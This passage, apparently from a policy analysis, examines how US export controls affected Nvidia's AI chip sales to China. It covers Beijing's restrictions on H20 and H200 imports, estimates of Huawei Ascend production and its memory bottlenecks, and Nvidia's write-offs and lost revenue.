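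The same chip had brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April. Competition cannot have changed enough in a few months to explain such a large fall, so Beijing's pressure is the likelier cause. But two other factors may have reduced sales. Washington had announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds but had not published a rule, so nobody knew the final terms. Chinese companies may also have been waiting for a better chip, which Trump offered them within months.

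### The H200 reopening of 2026

The H200 was a better test because customers had much more reason to want it. It is far faster than the H20 at arithmetic, and according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), it has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match. Trump approved its sale in December 2025. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had still not formally approved any imports (MLex, 2026).

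For several months, no buyer could meet both governments' conditions. The United States required customers to use the H200s inside China, but Beijing had told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Nvidia had orders for the chip but had not shipped any.

Price does not explain the delay. The chips incur a 25% tariff when they go through the United States, but Nvidia told investors it had been unable to pass any of this on to customers. In the same filing, Nvidia described the sales as restricted by the Chinese government. It also attributed a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s to diminished demand, which, given those restrictions, must mean the demand that Beijing would allow.

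In July Beijing began to let some chips in. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information that AsiaOne cites. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which relies on the Financial Times. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, had to approve each purchase. US licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, although Nvidia calls the licensed amounts small. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips.

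Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to 25 October assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, but the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, a small part of its total revenue. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s, so the recovery stayed well within Beijing's reported limit. If the Chinese market is worth about $24 billion in 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales up to October are 10% to 14% of it, slightly more than Bernstein forecast.

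Many more chips had not entered the mainland. In early November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales, because its licensed Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October came to less than $3.3 billion, or under $5,500 for each chip in the stockpile. Even in late 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on the unofficial Chinese market, or some $37,000 per chip.

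The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to have access to about a million H100-equivalents through overseas data centres at the end of 2026. If that is 30% of their total, as Hutong's estimate implies, the chips in Hong Kong would have added almost a fifth to the Chinese industry's computing power. This calculation is rough because it combines two organisations' figures, but it gives an idea of how much Beijing was willing to forgo.

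Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for the same server, about three times as much as a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the controls ban. Higher memory prices may explain some of the increase, but buyers would not have paid so much if they had been content with Huawei's chips. Some H200s reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries and indirect routes.

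The H200 episode counts against one version of Huang's argument, in which the controls drove Chinese customers to Huawei and they stayed there by choice. The customers wanted to buy from Nvidia again, but the Chinese government limited how many chips they could buy.

### Nvidia stops selling

On 17 November 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

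The timing suggests that national security concerns played some part in Nvidia's decision to stop the sales. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) connects those reports with closer scrutiny of the company's sales to China. BIS had released its rule on overseas data centres one day before Kress spoke. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips in Hong Kong would also have given Nvidia a good commercial reason to stop.

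Whatever the reason, Nvidia made this decision while it still held US licences, so its sales after 17 November cannot be used to measure Chinese demand or Beijing's intentions. The halt came after about three months of significant H200 deliveries, and a Chinese planner could reasonably take it as one more sign that American supply is unreliable.

### Would Beijing have pushed Nvidia out anyway?

Beijing's refusals have two plausible explanations, with very different implications for Huang's claim. Beijing may always have intended to replace Nvidia once Chinese companies could make good enough chips, in which case the controls at most sped up the replacement. Or it may have tolerated Nvidia until US restrictions convinced it that the supply could stop at any time. If so, the controls did cause Nvidia to lose the market, and the reopenings came too late.

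The history of industrial policy and Beijing's rationing of the H200 both support the first explanation. Beijing allowed some chips for training, where Chinese alternatives are weakest, and reserved inference for Chinese suppliers as far as it could. Governments protecting a young industry often do this, importing what local companies cannot make and blocking the rest. According to Tom's Hardware, Bernstein's analysts saw Beijing pushing for Chinese companies to meet up to 80% of domestic demand.

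Beijing left about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong during a shortage. Fear of being cut off would, by itself, more likely have led it to stockpile chips while it still could. Leaving them makes sense if Beijing mainly wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, or if it truly believed that the chips might contain a back door.

Yet the sequence of events favours the second explanation. Beijing could have blocked Nvidia at any time between 2022 and early 2025. Instead, it let Chinese companies spend billions of dollars on the H20. The pressure that kept the H20 out came in August and September 2025, after Washington had already stopped sales once. By then, the US bans of 2022, 2023 and 2025 had repeatedly proved wrong anyone in Beijing who argued for relying on a permitted Nvidia chip. Americans looking for ways to enforce the controls had also discussed kill switches, which gave Beijing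 a further reason to worry.

Fear of a cut-off can also lead a government to protect its own industry. If Beijing believes that Washington will block chip sales again, it needs Chinese chipmakers that can take over, and those companies need orders now. Leaving H200s in Hong Kong would then be a way to prepare for the next cut-off, so it does not prove that Beijing's motive is protectionist.

Some opponents of the controls accept that Beijing already had its own plans for self-sufficiency. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, wants the controls gone and thinks they are visibly backfiring. But in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he also complains that the debate ignores Beijing's third Big Fund, worth $47 billion and set up in May 2024, and its efforts to discourage purchases from Nvidia. He argues that cutting off willing Chinese customers helps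 Beijing achieve "the self-sufficiency it wants", which would mean the controls sped up a project that already existed.

That is the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. Beijing wanted to replace Nvidia long before 2022 but was not yet willing to accept the loss of computing power. The controls forced part of that loss on Chinese companies anyway, gave Beijing less reason to wait, and gave Chinese chipmakers months in which Nvidia could sell almost nothing in China. It is unknown how much time this saved Beijing. If it was one or two years, Huang is blaming the controls for a loss Nvidia would soon have suffered anyway, but if it was ten, the controls caused most of that loss.

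The reopenings show that a US licence alone no longer brings Nvidia's Chinese customers back. If Beijing always meant to push Nvidia out, repealing the chip controls would at best delay its exit. If Beijing acted out of distrust, Washington would have to convince it that sales would continue under the next president and after the next scandal. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues after Huang's return that China cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

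Three kinds of evidence could help separate the explanations. If Chinese procurement rules already set quotas for domestic AI chips in data centres before October 2022, the plan to replace Nvidia predates the controls. If Beijing was just as quick to replace foreign products that Washington never restricted, US controls were probably not the reason. The timing of Beijing's approvals could also help. A government acting out of distrust should buy less from Nvidia after each new US restriction, while a protectionist one should do so whenever Huawei has more to sell, even if Washington has changed nothing.

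The chips in Hong Kong may give the earliest evidence of why Beijing refuses Nvidia's products. A later US ban cannot take back chips that Chinese companies have already installed, so the risk of a cut-off is a weak reason to refuse them. The November rule has also made it harder to rent computing power abroad, so China has more to lose by refusing. If Nvidia is willing to release the chips and Beijing still turns them away, its motive is much more likely to be protecting Chinese chipmakers or fear of back doors.

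## How close is Huawei to replacing Nvidia?

Huawei is nowhere near replacing Nvidia worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and it expects most of the gap to remain in 2030. For Huang's argument to hold, Huawei would only have to supply what Nvidia could otherwise have sold in China. Huawei probably can't do that yet, mainly because it is short of memory, and the chip controls did not cause that shortage.

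### How good are Huawei's chips?

Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, and the company is moving to the Ascend 950 in 2026. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is a fairer comparison because Nvidia sells it now. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit operations.

The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic design but different memory, each meant for one stage of running a language model. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little reading from memory. It then writes the answer, which depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory. The 950PR, designed for the first stage, reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Epoch AI thinks it probably uses a cheaper kind of memory than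 HBM. The 950DT, designed for the second stage, reads 4.0 terabytes a second, slightly more than the H100 and half as much as the B300.

Both versions of the 950 are slower at arithmetic than the 910C, the chip they succeed. McGuire puts the 910C at about 80% of the H200's speed on paper and the 950 at about 50%, and suggests that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips. According to Epoch AI, many 910Cs contained large dies made by TSMC, and Huawei shrank the dies for the 950 so that SMIC could produce enough working ones. Performance in use is lower than on paper. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only about 60% as well as an H100.

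### How much computing power does Huawei produce?

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the memory Huawei can get from each source and calculating how many chips that memory is enough for. The table gives Epoch's median estimates for 2026. The last two columns show them in H100-equivalents, using McGuire's figure of 80% of an H100 for each 910C.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
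|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Over the same year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, mostly from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, each 6.6 times as fast on average, for about 26 times Huawei's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

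Huawei does slightly better on memory bandwidth. Multiplying each row of the table by the chip's bandwidth gives Huawei the equivalent of about 1.15 million H100s, or 5–6% of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI's own figure is lower, at 1.4%, because it counts only chips that use Chinese HBM.

These estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative.

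The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high. An analyst quoted in Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026) said that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was aiming to produce HBM only from the end of 2026. An industry source in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* thought the HBM3 generation was unlikely to reach mass production this year. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without saying where it came from. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's share would drop to 3.3%.

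However, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so either the deliveries will run into 2027 or Huawei has more high-bandwidth memory than Epoch AI thinks.

The total of 1.5 million chips has some outside support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship that many. Dividing Huawei's expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion by 1.5 million gives $8,000 per chip, which is close to the price of a 950PR at the start of the year (about 60,000 yuan, or between $8,000 and $9,000).

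### What did earlier estimates get wrong?

Two earlier estimates of Huawei's production came from analysts who favour the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the first in September 2025, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). (Its lead author, Dylan Patel, is not Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who debated Huang.) McGuire published the second in December, with a median case and an aggressive one.

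| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 300,000 without new foreign HBM | not given |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% in 2025, 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% in 2026 |

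McGuire meant the aggressive case to be implausibly generous to Huawei, but it matches Epoch AI's later count for 2025. The US Commerce Department's earlier estimate of 200,000 chips for all of China was further from that count. Some of the confusion was about which year a figure applied to. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for that year and expected the collapse in 2026.

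Huang is right that Washington underestimated Huawei. But doubling the number of Huawei's chips in 2025 only raises its computing power from under 3% of Nvidia's to 5%. McGuire expects that percentage to fall afterwards, even in the aggressive case, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster.

Patel and colleagues forecast a collapse in 2026 that did not happen. They expected enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 240,000. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei used it in half of its 2026 output. Some of the foreign stockpile also lasted longer than they had expected.

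The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes its figures for Chinese and worldwide HBM production from SemiAnalysis. An error in those figures would affect both estimates. Huawei's own complaints about shortages are more independent evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

### Why can't Huawei make more chips?

To make an Ascend chip, Huawei needs logic dies, memory and a factory that can package them together. US restrictions limit the supply of both dies and memory.

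Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 but later obtained nearly three million TSMC dies, enough for about 1.5 million of its 910C chips, which contain two each. As that stock runs out, Huawei has to rely on SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

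SMIC also produces more defective dies. Manufacturers print many dies on one silicon wafer, and the yield is the fraction that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area of the die)

Epoch AI describes a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of 12%. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres and the 950's about 400, so at that defect rate their yields would be 18% and 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many working 950 dies as 910C dies. Huawei gave up speed per chip to get more working dies.

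High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit on Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues report that China acquired 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the memory controls. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so this would supply about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. By its figures, chips that use foreign HBM provide 43% of Huawei's computing power this year, and Huawei will have to replace most of that before its output can grow.

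Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough HBM to fill the gap. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for some 250,000 of the 910C. They calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output instead of 4%. The shortage may continue into Huawei's next generation. In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) relays a report that Huawei has told customers its next flagship will rely largely on South Korean memory and has asked some to supply the memory themselves.

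SMIC's capacity may have become a problem too. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have spare dies by the end of 2025, but TrendForce, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the authorities were rationing its output and directing it to Huawei. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, has since admitted that China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips. These accounts are compatible because chips like the 950PR don't need HBM, so the supply of dies becomes the next limit on how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI treats its forecasts as upper bounds because they assume that HBM is always the limit, and dies or packaging could run short first.

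These shortages come from other export controls, not the chip controls. Memory controls keep out foreign HBM, equipment controls hold back SMIC and CXMT, and the rules on foreign factories stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

### What does Nvidia's absence do for Huawei?

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips want more of Huawei's, but Huawei was already selling all it could make. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out and that domestic chips could not fully replace the H200. In October, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the supply of Ascend chips still fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more, faster, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told the Wall Street Journal that even five times China's estimated output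 would not be enough.

When supply cannot grow, extra demand mostly raises prices. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, blaming tight component supplies. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that the price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, largely because high-bandwidth memory had become more expensive. Some of the demand goes to other Chinese companies. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, has doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, although Huawei remains ByteDance's largest domestic supplier.

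The share of Nvidia's Chinese business that Huawei could replace depends on how much Nvidia would otherwise have sold there. One possible measure is a fifth of Nvidia's current output, since McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 20% to 25%. Another is the three million H200s that Nvidia exports to China in 2026 in one of McGuire's scenarios.

| What Huawei would have to replace | H100-equivalents | Huawei's 2026 output as a share of it |
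|---|---|---|
| All of Nvidia's 2026 output | 23 million | 4% |
| A fifth of that output | 4.6 million | 19% |
| Three million H200s | 3 million | 29% |
| The H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 0.6 million | 147% |

Huawei's output looks small compared with every row of the table except the chips in Hong Kong, and even that row overstates what Huawei replaces. Memory limits Huawei's output, so it would have made nearly all of its 2026 chips even if Nvidia were also in the market.

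Huang could answer that Huawei will make more chips later if Nvidia is kept out of China, because higher prices and guaranteed customers let Huawei and its suppliers build more factories. Production figures for 2026 are too early to test this. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, according to Patel and colleagues. The increase followed the chip controls, but Huawei also had reason to build its own factories after it lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020. Patel and colleagues expect China to keep pursuing self-sufficiency at the same pace even if Nvidia returns.

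### Do Huang's answers close the gap?

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Chinese companies make up for slower chips by using twice as many. Two Ascend 950s match one H200 at arithmetic, but it takes nearly seven to match a B300. To produce as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 46 million Ascend 950s, some 30 times its total output of Ascend chips that year. Huang was broadly right that Huawei has shipped "millions" of chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 and SemiAnalysis's for 2024 and 2025 add up to 2.8 million, less than half the number Nvidia will make in 2026 alone.

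He also argued that China's abundant electricity makes up for less efficient chips. McGuire agrees that China equals or surpasses the United States in generating power. Cheap electricity lets a company run inefficient chips that would be too expensive to run elsewhere, but it doesn't produce more chips. The 4% figure compares chips at full speed without counting the power they use, so it already treats Huawei's electricity as free. Huang's point would be stronger if American data centres were so short of power that they had to leave chips idle. Even then, about 96% of Nvidia's 2026 output would have to sit idle before Huawei's could match the rest.

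Huang's strongest answer concerns networking. Chips working on the same model constantly exchange data, and they sit idle when the links between them are slow. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others even when all 72 are sending at once. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes a second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips, and each can send 400 gigabytes a second even when all are sending at once. Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, which would be more than 384,000 chips if each system has 384.

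Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Their connections can't all run at full speed at once, so Huawei arranged the chips in levels: 64 to a rack, 16 racks to a pod, and eight pods to the whole system. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. This design is better suited to the many recent models that consist of numerous small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word fragment. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are tiny, so wide links matter less. Epoch AI thinks good software could make such a system competitive, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show whether it is.

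A larger network helps Huawei make better use of its chips but doesn't increase its supply of them. On 4-bit arithmetic, a full SuperPoD matches about 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's racks. McGuire calculated that even in the aggressive case Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, equal to roughly 10,000 of those racks. Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks over the same period.

Huang also argued that design matters more than the manufacturing process, so older processes are good enough. Huawei's plans partly support him. It aims to double the speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028, while SMIC's process will become only about 20% denser. Most of that fourfold increase must therefore come from larger dies or from putting more of them in each package. But larger dies have lower yields, and a fault in a large package can waste everything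 inside it. Nvidia can use the same methods and also has a denser process. Huawei's switch from the 910C to the slower 950 is a practical test of Huang's claim, because Huawei made it when it could no longer count on TSMC.

### Could Huawei catch up by 2030?

Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease over the next few years while its chips fall further behind Nvidia's. By 2027 Nvidia's best chip should be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, up from about seven times now. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in 2024.

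To combine these trends, Epoch AI counts only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, which leaves out the 950PR and any chips made with foreign memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as rival Chinese designers compete for it, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

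| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei would then produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Huawei's whole domestic supply would raise that share to only 11%. Huawei could also build more chips that use slower memory, like the 950PR, but its published plans through 2029 don't include any.

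Epoch AI also sketches an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese manufacturers make two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

This result is much better for Huawei when compared with what Nvidia might sell in China, which is the comparison that matters for Huang's argument. If China bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output, it would get about 20 million H100-equivalents. Huawei could supply 60% to 90% of that in 2030. It would then come close to filling Nvidia's old place in China, while remaining far smaller worldwide. To get there, Huawei would have to roughly double its output every year from 2026, and the forecast is very rough because Huawei has not published specifications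 for the chip it involves. The scenario also doesn't support Huang's claim about what causes the growth. Growth in this scenario depends on how fast Chinese companies can produce memory, which the memory and equipment controls affect more directly than the chip controls do.

Huawei has some advantages that a comparison of raw arithmetic misses. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which the two chips would offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, a much smaller lead than it has per chip. The tie on bandwidth may not last, since a 60% increase from $20,000 would make bandwidth more expensive on the 950DT than on the B300. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan, who is more optimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI is, thinks the effective gap is narrowing because Huawei is improving whole systems,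 including packaging, optical links and software.

Huawei's sales are also growing quickly. It will make nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, and it is charging more for them. But its expected AI chip revenue for the year is $12 billion, which Nvidia's data-centre business earned in about 12 days of the quarter to July.

Huawei's plans for the 2030s rely on LogicFolding, a way of stacking two or more layers of logic. Stacking lets Huawei fit more transistors above each square millimetre even if SMIC cannot print smaller ones. Signals also travel a shorter distance between layers than across a wide die. Huawei reports that its first phone chip built this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. It wants to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

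An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. Both dies in a stack have to work, so with the yields in Epoch AI's example, half of stacked phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacked AI chips with 800-square-millimetre dies would. Stacking also traps heat, and an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with about ten for a phone chip. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

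Supporters of the controls still have reason to take LogicFolding seriously. China has a strong packaging industry and can still import most of the machines that bond chip layers together. If Huawei can use LogicFolding at scale, the equipment controls will restrict the company less, and Huang's forecast of a strong Chinese competitor will become more plausible.

### What has Huawei sold abroad?

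Huang's larger worry is that Chinese chips will spread to the rest of the world. So far Huawei has announced more plans than sales abroad. In June 2026 it was considering putting Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). It has also explored markets in Egypt and Malaysia. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reports that Malaysia was considering Ascend chips for its national AI programme, which would make it the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was offering steep discounts, but Washington had warned that using the chips could violate US export rules, which gives foreign buyers a reason to hesitate at any price.

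Later in September, Huawei postponed its global rollout because it could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu confirmed in October that Huawei had no plan for a full overseas expansion for the time being.

Huawei has since begun serving foreign customers without selling them chips. On 30 November its cloud business started renting computing power from Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China, two months after it opened the service at home, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting could spread Huawei's platform, because developers who use the service learn to work with Ascend. But the chip shortage limits this business too, because chips used for foreign customers are unavailable to Chinese companies.

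McGuire also argues that, because of the shortage, keeping Nvidia out of China helps keep Huawei's chips there. If Nvidia sold large numbers of H200s to China, Chinese companies would need fewer Ascends, and Huawei could export them. Chinese cloud companies could also use the extra chips to build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. Huang would expect Nvidia's sales in China to hold Huawei back abroad, because competition would take away the profits and customers that Huawei needs to expand.

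The effect McGuire describes is likely to be stronger while Huawei can sell all its chips in China. The one Huang describes could become stronger once Chinese memory production catches up and Huawei has chips to spare. Based on Epoch AI's forecasts, that is unlikely before the end of the decade. A large export order before then would be evidence against McGuire's argument, especially if Huawei filled it while Chinese customers were still waiting for chips.

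## What have the controls cost Nvidia and the United States?

Nvidia has written off almost $5 billion on chips it could not sell in China. It has probably also missed tens of billions of dollars in sales, but other customers have bought so much that its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. The loss to the United States is smaller and harder to measure, because some of the chips China did not get went to other buyers.

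### Are Huang's figures right?

In his May 2025 interview with Stratechery, Huang gave four figures for the damage done by the H20 ban. They measure different things, and adding them together would count some of the money twice.

| Huang's figure | What it measures | How it compares with Nvidia's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.5 billion written off | A recorded loss | Nvidia recorded $4.5 billion |
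| $15 billion of sales given up | An estimate of missed revenue | Equal to about eight months of H20 sales at the early-2025 rate |
| About $3 billion of lost tax | An estimate based on missed sales | Nvidia's profit margins and tax rates imply $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion |
| $50 billion a year | A forecast of the whole Chinese market | Nvidia's best year in China brought in $25 billion |

A company writes something off when it no longer expects to recover what it paid for it. The $5.5 billion was Nvidia's estimate from April 2025, which Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, traces to a regulatory filing. The charge Nvidia reported at the end of May was $4.5 billion, covering H20 stock and parts it had promised to buy. Nvidia then sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge (Nvidia, 2025).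 In the first half of its 2027 financial year, it wrote off another $0.4 billion on the H200, whose sales Beijing was restricting. The recorded losses therefore come to about $4.7 billion, which Nvidia made in operating profit in less than six days in the quarter to October 2026.

The $15 billion is a reasonable estimate. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between 27 January and 9 April 2025, or about $63 million a day. At that rate it would have sold $15 billion more by early December and $18 billion more by the end of its financial year. Nvidia's own estimate of the early lost sales was higher. It said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter to April and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Both estimates may be too high, because Chinese companies were probably stocking up before a ban they expected.

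The board's targets for executive pay imply an even larger loss. According to The Energy Mag, the highest revenue target for the year fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 restrictions. That $30 billion reduction is twice Huang's figure, although a pay target is not a forecast. Nvidia's revenue for the year was $215.9 billion, above even the original target.

Huang's tax figure of $3 billion looks too high. It is 20% of the $15 billion in sales, close to the 21% federal rate, but companies pay that tax on profit. He may have applied the rate to sales by mistake or included other taxes, such as those that employees pay. If the H20 had been as profitable as the rest of Nvidia's business, $15 billion of sales would have produced about $9 billion of profit, and the tax at 21% would have been $1.9 billion. Nvidia paid about 15% in mid-2025, partly because of a deduction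 for income earned abroad, and at that rate the tax would have been $1.4 billion.

The write-off and the missed sales also overlap, because revenue from selling the H20s would have paid for the parts Nvidia wrote off. Nvidia's total loss on $15 billion of missed sales is therefore at most $15 billion, and less if it avoided any of the manufacturing costs.

Huang first gave the $50 billion figure as a forecast, telling CNBC on 6 May 2025 that China would probably be a $50 billion market in two or three years (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*). Two weeks later he told Thompson that the market "is about $50 billion a year", and he was still using the figure that November, according to VectorShift. It covers sales by every company, so Nvidia could have earned all of it only if it had no competitors. Huang's forecast may have been too low, though. If Chinese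 companies had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips and had raised their spending as fast as American companies, the market could have passed $50 billion by now.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue came from China?

Nvidia counted its Chinese revenue by customers' billing addresses until late 2025, when it switched to the location of their headquarters. The two methods give different figures because many companies pay through offices abroad. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.7 billion of revenue from Singapore for the 2025 financial year, counted by billing address. Counted by headquarters, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for only $4.4 billion, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026).

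Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2026 year covers most of calendar 2025.

| Financial year or quarter | Total revenue | China, by billing address | China, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion (26%) | |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion (21%) | |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion (17%) | $12.3 billion (20%) |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion (13%) | $25.0 billion (19%) |
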